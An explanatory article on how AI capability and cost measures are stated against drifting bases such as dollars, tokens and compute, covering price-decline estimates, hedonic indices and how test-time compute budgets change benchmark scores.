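# Fixed and restated bases for measuring AI capability and risk as compute gets cheaper

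## What does it mean to hold a measure of AI fixed or to restate it?

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence describe it with numbers. They report the share of test problems a system solved and the price of running it, and some lawmakers classify AI models by the amount of computation used to make them. Each of these numbers has a *measurement basis*, the quantity against which it is stated, such as dollars, hours of human work, computer operations or points on an index.

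These bases change in value. A dollar buys more computation each year, so a result that cost $50 in one year took less computation than one that cost $50 three years later. Anyone who compares AI systems over time can keep the original basis or *restate* the number, meaning re-express it after the value of its basis has changed. The same choice applies to ordinary prices. A nominal price is what a buyer paid at the time, while an inflation-adjusted price converts that amount into the money of one chosen year. If a loaf went from $1 to $2 while money lost half its value, its nominal price doubled and its adjusted price stayed the same.

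### The basic quantities

A *benchmark* is a standard test with a fixed set of tasks, used to compare AI systems. Most of the systems discussed here are language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and then produce text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *training*, when a model learns from data, from *inference*, when it applies what it has learned to produce an output. A developer pays for training before release and for inference every time someone uses the model.

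*Compute* means computing resources. It is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP used to produce a model, and *inference compute* is the number the model uses when it works on a task. FLOPS, with a capital S, means operations per second and describes the speed of a chip. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) warns that many papers use FLOP and FLOPS interchangeably. The same confusion appears in writing on regulation. For example, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes compute thresholds as measured in operations per second, although figures such as 10^25 are totals for a whole training run.

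Language models read and write in *tokens*, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Companies usually charge by the million tokens, so the token links compute to money. By a common approximation, inference takes 2N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters (the learned values the model uses for that token), because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. The paper on a benchmark called *GIM* (2026) assumes about 10^11 active parameters for a leading model, which gives 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. One full test of a model on GIM takes about 56 million tokens, or about 10^19 FLOP, excluding the tokens used by the models that grade the answers. A token doesn't represent a fixed amount of compute, since a model with a tenth as many active parameters would need only a tenth of the arithmetic to produce the same number of tokens.

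### The score curve and its two readings

How well a system performs often depends on how much money, computation or time it may use. Let x be the amount used on a task, in dollars, tokens or hours, and let s(x) be the score the system reaches with that amount. We call s the system's *score curve*. The score may be the share of benchmark tasks the system solves, or its chance of success on a single task.

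In December 2024, ARC Prize measured two points on such a curve by testing a preview of OpenAI's model o3 on ARC-AGI-1, its benchmark of visual puzzles. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that the system scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles with 6 samples, or attempts, and 33.5 million tokens in total. With 1,024 samples and 5.7 billion tokens, it scored 87.5%.

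Two measures reduce such a curve to one number. *Score at fixed expenditure* is s(B), the score at a chosen budget B. Under the $10,000 limit of ARC Prize's public leaderboard, o3 scored 75.7%. *Expenditure at fixed score* is the smallest x for which s(x) reaches a chosen target T. For a target of 85%, the threshold for ARC Prize's grand prize, the two o3 runs show only that this expenditure lies between 33.5 million and 5.7 billion tokens.

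Researchers in numerical optimisation, who compare programs that search for the best solution to a mathematical problem, have argued over the same choice for years. On a graph with budget along the bottom and quality up the side, a fixed budget is a vertical line and a fixed target is a horizontal one. In *COCO*, Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016) prefer a fixed target because it gives ratios that are easy to interpret, such as "ten times faster". They argue that differences in quality are harder to interpret because there is no way to know in advance how much harder the better value was to reach. Benchmark percentages have the same problem. FrontierMath is a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems, and a model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third. But as *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* points out, such scores rank the models and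 show little more.

Some curves never reach the horizontal line, and the tester then learns only that reaching it takes a larger budget than the system had used when the test stopped. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) favours fixed budgets on this point, because every real computation has a limit and so their results are always well defined.

Hansen and colleagues measure expenditure by counting how many times a program evaluates a candidate solution. They avoid processor time because it varies with the machine, the programming language and the coding style. The count means the same thing ten years later, and readers who want hours can usually convert it for their own machine. AI testers have no unit this stable, because the compute a dollar buys changes from year to year and the work a token represents varies by model.

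How much a drifting budget distorts a measure depends on how steeply scores rise with inference compute. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen et al., 2026) reports how leading models scored on seven benchmarks as they were given more of it. At budgets typical of published tests, models scored well below what they could reach with more compute on FrontierMath, on Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions from many fields) and on cybersecurity tasks. The gap was much smaller on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and on two software engineering benchmarks. Where extra compute barely raises the score, getting ten times as many tokens per dollar hardly changes the result, and the choice of basis matters little. Where scores rise steeply, the same fall in prices can be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

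### A worked example

Suppose a system needs 80 million tokens to complete a task. In year 0, tokens cost $10 per million, so the task costs $800. The system stays the same, but the token price falls tenfold each year, so the task costs $80 in year 1 and $8 in year 2.

Two testers examine the same AI system every year. The first always allows $50 of compute. The second also starts with $50 but cuts the budget tenfold each year, in step with the price of compute.

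| Year | Cost of the task | Fixed budget | Result | Falling budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $800 | $50 (5 million tokens) | fails | $50 (5 million tokens) | fails |
| 1 | $80 | $50 (50 million tokens) | fails | $5 (5 million tokens) | fails |
| 2 | $8 | $50 (500 million tokens) | passes | $0.50 (5 million tokens) | fails |

The task costs 800/10^n dollars in year n. That falls below the fixed budget of $50 between years 1 and 2, when 10^n exceeds 16. If the budget also falls, to 50/10^n dollars in year n, the task costs 16 times the budget every year and the system never passes.

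Both testers are right. The first has found that in year 2 anyone with $50 can have the task done, whether to help or to harm, and the second has found that the system itself has not changed.

If the developer reworks the system so that it needs 4 million tokens instead of 80 million, it passes under either budget at once, because $50 bought 5 million tokens even in year 0. The falling budget therefore removes the effect of cheaper tokens without hiding a real improvement. But this works only if the second tester ties the budget to the price of a token. The price of the finished task falls both when tokens get cheaper and when the system needs fewer of them, so a budget tied to that price would hide the improvement too.

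Something close to the example happened in June 2025, when OpenAI cut the price of the released version of o3 from $10 to $2 per million input tokens and from $40 to $8 per million output tokens. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, described it as "the very same model". A task that had cost $200 now cost $40, which would have brought it within a $50 limit. ARC Prize reran its test after the cut and saw no difference in performance, Digitpatrox reported. The retest covers one kind of task, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's statement that it had only made the software that runs the model more efficient.

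### Four bases and how they drift

A dollar buys more computation over time because chips and software improve and prices fall. Human working time, the basis for statements such as "this model can do a four-hour job", also changes as a measure because people change how they work. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, notes that many software developers now run AI agents on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. Better methods and data also let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute, and "effective compute" is an attempt to adjust for this.

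The remaining basis is the statistical scale, on which researchers give each model a single number estimated from many test results. The size of a point can change when they change the assumptions behind the estimate. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that a unit is stable only if one more point always means the same amount of improvement, just as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. He compares the Epoch Capabilities Index, a widely used scale of this type, to IQ, and argues that going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100.

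### Restating, correcting and replacing

A measure of AI is restated when its unit changes. Published numbers about AI also change when someone corrects an error or replaces the test, and it is easy to mistake either for a restatement.

ARC Prize's revisions to its cost estimates for the o3 preview were corrections. It first put the smaller run at about $20 per puzzle, then raised the figure to $200 (Ord, 2025). *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (Gülen, 2025) reported that the estimate for the larger run rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle. In December 2025 ARC Prize lowered the two figures to $26 and $4,560. The runs had ended a year before, and their token counts were on record. But the preview had no list price, so ARC Prize used o1-pro's price in March 2025 and o3-pro's, $80 per million tokens, in December.

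The stand-in price mattered because, at $200 per puzzle, the 100 private puzzles would have cost $20,000, twice the limit under which the 75.7% score had qualified for the leaderboard. Even the revised table seems to mix two prices. Three of its four rows work out at $80 per million tokens, and the row for the smaller run on 400 public puzzles at about $600, roughly the rate behind the $200 estimate. The table therefore lists those public puzzles at $167 each and the private ones at $26, although the system used fewer tokens on each public puzzle.

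Replacing a measure is different from holding it fixed or restating it. By the end of 2024, ARC-AGI-1 was close to saturation, where leading systems score too high for a test to distinguish them, and ARC Prize was preparing a harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize expected o3 to score perhaps under 30% on the new test, even with a large budget. A drop from o3's 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 to 30% on ARC-AGI-2 would have come entirely from the new puzzles.

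The old number remains true after a restatement, since the task in the example did cost $800 in year 0. After a correction, nobody should use the old number any more. After a replacement, it is still valid for the old test, but there is no fixed conversion between it and scores on the new one. The only way to connect the two series is to run some of the same systems on both tests.

### The case for each choice

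One argument for keeping the basis fixed is that it is harder to manipulate. A tester who announces a $50 budget before seeing any results cannot adjust it later to flatter a product, and a regulator who writes a number into law cannot quietly raise it for a favoured company. Restating a measure requires someone to choose an exchange rate. In late 2025 ARC Prize announced, in a note that Willison reproduced, that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per puzzle, an efficiency gain of about 390 times over the o3 preview. That comparison assumed the older run cost about $4,500 per puzzle. Earlier estimates of $3,000 and $30,000 would have made the gain about 260 times or about 2,600 times. Each estimate could have been used in good faith, but someone who wanted a larger or smaller gain could have picked the one that produced it.

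The opposing view is that a basis can keep the same figure while what it measures changes. The first tester in the example kept the figure at $50, but the test grew from 5 million tokens to 500 million, so it would be a mistake to read the pass in year 2 as evidence of a cleverer system. The same objection applies to fixed compute thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that advocates having the means to pause AI development, calls for regulators to have the power to revise these thresholds quickly, because better algorithms reduce the compute that a highly capable system requires.

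When prices change, a tester who holds the budget constant in dollars has to let the number of tokens vary, and vice versa. Testers who fix dollars and testers who fix tokens can therefore each accuse the other of changing the standard, and in a sense both are right.

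## How fast does the cost of a given level of performance fall?

To restate a dollar budget, a tester needs to know how fast prices have changed, but published estimates for AI vary widely. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell 7% a year by one method and 40% a year by another, and cited earlier research that found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Most of the disagreement comes from what each researcher held constant. Researchers can track the price of a single model from month to month, the lowest price at which any model reaches a given test score, or the average market price adjusted for changes in quality.

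Researchers report these rates as factors, percentages or changes in logarithms, so they have to be converted before they can be compared. If the natural log of a price falls by r in a year, something that cost a dollar costs e^(−r) dollars a year later. A fall of 0.51 leaves 60 cents, which is a 40% fall, or a factor of 1.7. Quarterly rates compound, so a price that falls 47% a quarter is 0.53^4, or about 0.079, of its original level after a year. That is about a thirteenth of the original price, a fall of 92%, or 2.5 in logs.

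### Following the cheapest model

The most common method measures expenditure at fixed score across a whole market. The researcher chooses a benchmark and a target score, finds the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date, and fits a trend to the prices.

In 2024 the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, tracked the price of reaching fixed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The price of one score fell 1,000-fold in three years. The price of a higher score, 83, had fallen 62-fold since GPT-4 first reached it in March 2023. A tenfold fall each year fits both series fairly well. Stanford's AI Index found a faster fall for models as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that their price fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07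 in October 2024, or about 19-fold a year.

Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Epoch AI, used several performance thresholds and found the range of 9-fold to 900-fold that Zhu cites. They tracked the price per token, which leaves out the number of tokens a model needs. That number has grown with *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Such a model can have a lower price per token than its predecessor and still cost more per answer.

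*The plunging price of thought*, a later Epoch AI report by Emberson and Roodman (2026), priced whole answers and found that the cost of a given level of performance had fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* lists the report's five benchmarks as a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, the first three levels of FrontierMath, chess puzzles, a set of puzzles called Mystery Game, and GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. For each score, Emberson and Roodman used the cheapest combination of model, token budget and reasoning-length setting available at each date.

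*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives an example. OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question, and just under 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. The score is adjusted for guessing, which would get a quarter of the questions right, so 75% corresponds to 81.25% correct answers. The yearly rate of decline is uncertain because Roodman and Bye date o3 to 31 January 2025, when OpenAI released the smaller o3-mini. OpenAI released o3 itself in April.

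The 13-fold figure averages over rates that differ considerably. The cost fell 7-fold to 10-fold a year on the game puzzles and 16-fold to 19-fold on mathematics. The rate also depended on how long models had been able to reach the score. The cost of reaching a new score fell 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, but two years later it was falling 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors arrive, but they didn't test this explanation.

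Benchmarks probably exaggerate how much cheaper useful work has become. Pplware notes that Emberson and Roodman concede that developers can train models specifically for well-known tests, and that customers don't move to the cheapest model every time a new one appears. A reader who commented on the summary by Roodman and Bye added that work in production needs retries, checking and a person to approve the result, and expected that cost to fall much more slowly. The claim that the trend goes back five years has weaker support than the rest. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that the report tracked prices only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier ones.

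### Algorithms, chips and competition

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, also priced whole test runs, and they tried to find out why the price fell. They collected archived price pages from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, for April 2024 to November 2025. For each model they took the lowest price any provider charged and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model had used on a benchmark. Then they estimated

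log(cost of the test run) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

where t is time and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), a transformation that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in log cost among models with the same score.

The main sample leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. In that sample, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on GPQA Diamond and the mock AIME. The average fall on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, was similar but much less certain, because prices were available for only 19 models. With all models included, the falls were smaller by almost a factor of two.

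Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they found slower price declines than Cottier and colleagues did. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they started a year later and so missed the earliest price cuts, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Even so, they found that the cost of reaching the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest band. This fits Emberson and Roodman's finding that prices drop fastest soon after a score is first reached, because the highest scores are usually the newest.

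To isolate algorithmic progress, Gundlach and colleagues looked at *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the learned parameters. Any company can run such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. The researchers divided the fall in hardware prices out of the price trend for these models and were left with a fall of about 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms for running models. This assumes that sellers of open-weight models had thin and fairly stable profit margins. If those margins shrank during the period, some of the 3-fold fall came from competition.

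Hardware accounts for less of the fall in cost. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of newly bought AI chips, adjusted for inflation, rose about 49% a year from early 2023 to the end of 2025, so the same computation needed about 33% less spending on chips each year.

While the cost of reaching a fixed score fell, the cost of running the leading models rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because newer leading models are larger and reason for longer. The cost per task can rise even when a listed price falls. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came with a 75% cut in the price of storing text for reuse, but Artificial Analysis measured its cost at $3.69 per task, up from $3.14 for the previous version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026).

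### Matched-model and hedonic indices

Statistical agencies have dealt with a similar problem in measuring computer prices for decades, because each year's machines are better than the last. A *matched-model index* follows the price of each existing product, and a new product counts only from its second month on sale. A *hedonic index* uses a regression to estimate how price depends on quality, and then to estimate how the price of a given quality has changed.

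Take a market with two AI models in January and four in July, where higher numbers mean greater capability.

| Model | Capability | Price per million tokens, January | Price per million tokens, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $5 | $5 |
| B | 2 | $10 | $10 |
| C | 2 | not yet on sale | $5 |
| D | 3 | not yet on sale | $10 |

A and B cost the same in both months, so the matched-model index doesn't move. The cheapest model with a capability of at least 2 went from $10 to $5, a fall of 50%. The average log price is the same in both months, but average capability rose from 1.5 to 2. In a regression on these six prices, the log price rises by about 0.42 per unit of capability, so the half-unit gain is worth 0.21 and the hedonic index falls 19%. The hedonic index falls by less than 50% because A and B are still on sale at their old prices and count as much as the new models.

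Zhu built both kinds of index for text and code models, in a version of the paper dated November 2026. The full data set contains 21,024 list prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers. Zhu estimated a capability number for each of 782 models from their benchmark scores, and could match 500 of them to prices. The regression is

log p = α + βθ + δ + ε

where p is the price a provider lists for a model in a given month, θ is the model's capability, β is the premium buyers pay for capability, δ is the effect of the month, and ε is whatever the rest leaves unexplained. The change in δ from one month to the next is the price change at constant capability. Zhu re-estimated the equation in overlapping 13-month windows and joined the results, because the premium for capability fell by almost half over the period.

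From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell 7% a year (0.07 in logs). The hedonic index fell 40% a year (0.51 in logs), with a 95% interval of 10% to 59% (0.11 to 0.89 in logs). The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, by 0.07 a year in logs, but the models also got better. Zhu estimates by regression that this improvement was worth 0.58 a year in logs, which leaves a net fall of 0.51.

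Most of the index's decline happened in a few months. It fell 0.15 in February 2025, 0.10 in May and 0.23 in September, with February and September together accounting for half of the total. Cheap, capable new models entered the data in each of those three months. They included OpenAI's o3-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in February, the two smaller versions of GPT-4.1 in May and those of GPT-5 in September. Models already on sale moved the index by at most 0.002 in any of the three months. When Zhu removed the new releases and reran the regression, the September fall disappeared, the May fall shrank by 86% and the February fall shrank by 57%. The February result is less clear partly because eight of that month's fifteen new entries were older models that the archive had only just picked up.

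From January to July 2026 the index rose by 0.05 in total, with an interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28. The 40% rate is therefore the average of a steep drop in 2025 and a flat stretch after it, so projecting that rate forward would be a mistake.

The result also depends on the start and end dates. Starting one month later, after the February drop, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43, while extending the original period to August 2026 raises it to 0.73. Zhu excluded August because its prices came from live web pages and all the earlier ones came from archived copies. This switch changed almost every listing between July and August, but the median price change was zero for the 203 models with prices in both months. Zhu decided to exclude August after seeing its numbers and against a rule set in advance. That would normally be a reason for suspicion, but the exclusion weakened the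 headline result, which was 0.73 in the first version, and the paper still reports the longer period.

A larger uncertainty comes from error in the capability estimates. Two other ways of handling this error give yearly falls of 0.75 and 0.89, and leaving out six benchmarks that developers may have trained on lowers all three rates to between 0.34 and 0.38. The central estimate in all six versions is still more than four times the matched-model rate, but the interval includes zero in two of the three versions that leave out those benchmarks.

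Zhu could not establish whether the quality-adjusted price of a *completed task* fell. That price is the list price multiplied by the number of tokens a model writes to finish a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis had measured those token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to assume that each model had used the same number in every earlier month. Three ways of building the index, which cover different months, gave yearly changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and all three intervals include zero. Zhu therefore withdrew the per-task result reported in the first version. The intervals are too wide to rule out either a large fall or a large rise.

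### Why a 40% fall and a 13-fold fall can both be right

A level of performance that costs $100 today would cost $60 in a year at Zhu's central rate and about $8 at Emberson and Roodman's rate, which is five times as high on a log scale.

One difference is that Emberson and Roodman tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score, while Zhu averaged over a market that included many older models. This is why the same prices gave falls of 50% and 19% in the four-model example. It can't fully explain the gap, though, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability. That price fell 37% a year for models above the January 2025 median and 57% a year, or only 2.3-fold, for models above the top-quarter mark.

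The choice of models, and the weight each one gets, may matter more. Zhu's main index isn't weighted by sales, so a model that nobody uses can count as much as a popular one. Usage records for 2025 were available for 56 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many providers. For these models, the hedonic index fell 7-fold (1.94 in logs) without usage weights and about 21-fold (3.07 in logs) when Zhu weighted the models by the tokens customers used. Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold lies between the two. But this check covers one marketplace in one year and uses a simpler form of the index, and the weighted figure could be from about 5-fold to 58-fold. Weighting by use could close the gap, but the data are too limited to tell whether it does.

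It's harder to say whether prices fall faster per token or per task. The cost of an answer is the price per token times the number of tokens, and Gundlach and colleagues found slower falls than Cottier and colleagues partly because they counted the tokens. But a strong new model may reach an old score with very little reasoning, and Emberson and Roodman could choose a low-reasoning setting. Zhu's data aren't enough to resolve this, because they include per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that made up Epoch's cheapest routes.

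The periods also differ, since Epoch's data begin in 2023 and Zhu's main index begins in 2025. Prices seem to have fallen somewhat faster in the earlier years. An OECD index cited by Zhu fell about 80% between March 2023 and January 2025, or 59% a year. However, that index covers more than text and code, and a 59% fall is still much smaller than a 13-fold one. When Zhu extended the series back to February 2024 with a simpler index, the central estimate dropped to 0.26 a year, with an interval that includes zero. The earlier starting date therefore probably explains only a small part of the gap.

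All these comparisons also rely on list prices, which is a problem because large customers negotiate discounts. Zhu used one official sales channel per provider, while Gundlach and colleagues took the cheapest offer from any provider, and neither could see those discounts. If the discounts grew over the period, the prices customers paid fell faster than list prices. Some companies may also sell below cost to win customers, in which case their investors are paying for part of the fall in price.

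### Choosing a rate for a restatement

The choice of rate makes a large difference even over a short period. The table shows a $50 budget from January 2025 restated for July 2026, assuming each yearly rate held for the full 18 months.

| Estimate | What stays constant | Yearly fall | $50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | the model, per token | 7% | $45 |
| Epoch AI, chips | the amount of computation | 33% | $27 |
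| Zhu, hedonic index | capability, averaged over the market, per token | 40% | $23 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | the score, among models that offered good value | 5-fold to 10-fold | $4.50 to $1.60 |
| Emberson and Roodman | the score, by the cheapest route | 13-fold | $1.10 |

A tester who wants to give the same model the same number of tokens should use that model's own price list. The matched-model index measures how such prices usually change. In the previous section's example, the token price of an unchanged system fell tenfold every year, which is much faster than is typical. OpenAI cut the price of o3 by 80% in June 2025, but such large cuts were rare enough that the average price of existing models barely moved.

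Chip prices are the better guide for holding physical computation constant, though a customer who rents computing time may see a different rate. Rates at fixed score are useful for questions about access. For example, a regulator may want to know when a skill that only large companies can now afford will cost a few dollars. That requires the price of the cheapest route, preferably on a benchmark close to the skill in question. How new the skill is also matters, since Emberson and Roodman's rates range from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold two years later. Rates at fixed score are a poor choice for restating a test budget, because they include the improvement in models that the test is supposed to detect.

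The hedonic index comes closest to what economists call a *deflator*, a single index that converts money spent on AI into a quantity of AI. It covers the whole range of models on sale, while the other methods follow a few of the cheapest. But to build a reliable one, statisticians would need the prices customers actually pay, the amounts they buy from each provider, and monthly counts of the tokens each model uses per task. None of these is public for most of the market. Statisticians would also need a capability scale that reliably measures the distances between models. Zhu notes that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics prices software in its consumer price index with matched models and no hedonic adjustment. An agency that treated AI services the same way would have recorded prices falling 7% a year while buyers got much better models for about the same money.

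## How much should a model be allowed to spend when it is tested?

Falling prices distort a test only if extra compute raises the score, and for a long time it rarely did. Testers limited the steps, tokens, hours or dollars a model could use, mainly to keep tests affordable and comparable. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, notes that anyone who sets such a limit assumes a bigger budget wouldn't change the result much. This was fair for earlier models, which lost track of long tasks and recovered badly from mistakes, so a larger budget mostly added expense. Since November 2025, the assumption has begun to fail for leading models on cybersecurity tasks. AISI and the security company Irregular found that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger.

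When a model's score keeps rising with the compute used in testing, a result such as 60% depends on the compute budget as well as the model. The tester then has to choose a budget, or summarise how the score changes with compute in a way that doesn't depend on one.

### Ways to summarise a score curve

METR's July 2026 note *Metrics of Agent Ability*, by Tom Cunningham, surveys ways to measure the ability of agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps. Most testers report the score at a fixed level of spending, which works well when extra spending soon stops raising the score much. Otherwise, the score depends on the chosen budget, and one model may lead at $10 and another at $1,000.

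Another common practice is to raise the budget until the score stops improving and report the score there, at the *practical plateau*. The tester needs a rule for when a curve counts as flat. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the AISI study by McFadyen and colleagues, uses

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

where y is the score and cap is the largest budget tested. A curve counts as flat if g is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, which means that the last doubling of the budget added less than 0.3 points. If the score never levels off, the plateau score doesn't exist. A curve can also flatten because the test has a time limit or a cap on steps, in which case the plateau belongs to the test and not to the model.

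A tester can instead report the slope, or how much each increase in spending adds. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* traces the usual way of drawing this to OpenAI's launch of its o1 model. The chart showed accuracy rising steadily, but on an axis where each equal step to the right multiplied the compute. Such a curve has the form

s = a + b log₁₀ x

so b is the number of points gained each time spending rises tenfold. The slope has a useful property when prices drift. If tokens become k times cheaper, the same x dollars buy k times as many, and the score becomes (a + b log₁₀ k) + b log₁₀ x. The whole line moves up but b stays the same. The drawback is that b alone doesn't show how good the model is, since a weak model and a strong one can improve at the same rate. METR also warns that some tasks follow no consistent curve. For others a power law fits better, and the measure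 to report is then the percentage gain in score for each 1% increase in spending.

The last option that involves only the agent is an *expenditure-adjusted score*, which subtracts the cost of the compute. The tester chooses a utility function U(s, x) that states how much a given score is worth after paying x for it. The adjusted score ŝ is the score that would be equally valuable if it were free:

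U(ŝ, 0) = max over x of U(s(x), x)

Take a customer who thinks one extra point is worth $2, so that U = s − x/2.

| Spending | Score | Score less cost | Spending after prices fall fourfold | Score less cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60 | 55 | $2.50 | 58.75 |
| $40 | 70 | 50 | $10 | 65 |
| $160 | 75 | −5 | $40 | 55 |

At the original prices, the customer does best by spending $10, which gives an adjusted score of 55. After the price cut, the best choice is the 70-point setting, and the adjusted score rises to 65 although the model is the same. For a customer who valued a point at $20, the adjusted score would have been 68 before the price cut. The measure therefore works only where people agree on what a point is worth. They may agree for a commercial task but are unlikely to for a dangerous capability.

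### How much low budgets understate

McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five attempts it received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and in the other five it received only an acknowledgement. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and when its record grew too long, it wrote a summary and continued from there. The researchers then compared scores at the budgets other testers typically use with scores at much larger ones.

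| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied between models, with a spread of more than 10 points either side of the average. The FrontierMath figure also comes from only 12 problems, so each problem is worth 8.3 points. If that figure is accurate, a tenfold fall in token prices would add about 12 points to an unchanged model's score under a fixed dollar budget. An 80% price cut, like the one OpenAI made to o3, would add about 8.

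The small gains on the software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, depend on the token limit from which they are measured. Published tests of TerminalBench allow about 0.9 million to 7.3 million tokens, and McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of that range. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. A generous limit lowers measured performance on these benchmarks only slightly, but a tight one may lower it a lot.

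Readers can't tell which kind of limit applied to many published scores. McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks, including leaderboards and developers' model documentation. They found no token budget in 42 and no cost limit in 57.

By AISI's rule for flatness, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models in a related set of cybersecurity tests were still improving at 50 million. Every model levelled off on HealthBench within the usual budget. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes more firmly that returns run out, because performance levelled off past some number of tokens in every release period it examined. The two findings are compatible if the newest models level off only at budgets larger than those AISI tried.

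A model's score depends on both the total budget and whether the tester uses it for one long attempt or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared a single attempt with ten attempts at a tenth of the budget each, counting the ten as a success if any one succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the score rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse when the budget was split.

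Both the divided and undivided scores assume that someone can recognise a correct answer. The main results also gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right, even when it had no feedback. Counting only the first or last submission lowered the scores on most benchmarks. The higher scores are realistic for tasks such as programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, but less so for expert questions whose answers nobody can check quickly.

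### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models might score higher because they solve new tasks, solve the old ones with fewer tokens, or succeed more consistently. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately. *Reach* is the share of tasks a model solved in at least two attempts, *efficiency* is the number of output tokens it needed for those tasks, and *reliability* is how often it solved them.

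Reach improved with newer models on all six benchmarks in this analysis, most strongly on FrontierMath and the cybersecurity tasks. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench. Efficiency improved on four of the six, with no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models also take on harder tasks, which may need more tokens and so could have hidden efficiency gains. But the pattern was much the same when the researchers looked only at tasks that all the models could solve.

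This result affects the choice between the two basic ways to read a score curve. The spending needed to reach a fixed score would capture the whole improvement if each new model did the same work with a tenth of the tokens. But a model that can solve more tasks may reach scores that its predecessor did not reach at any tested budget, which leaves no earlier spending figure to compare. Comparing scores at a low fixed budget can also miss the improvement if the newly solved tasks need the most tokens.

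### The cap on AISI's cybersecurity tests

AISI estimates how long each task in its cybersecurity suite would take a human expert, then uses a model's successes and failures to work out the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. For its published trend, it caps each task at 2.5 million tokens. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the cap is meant to keep results comparable over time and acknowledges that it understates what the models can do.

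The cap also keeps the measure usable. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, a tester needs tasks that the model fails often enough. AISI's suite has only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Even under the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI says that without the cap, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a time horizon.

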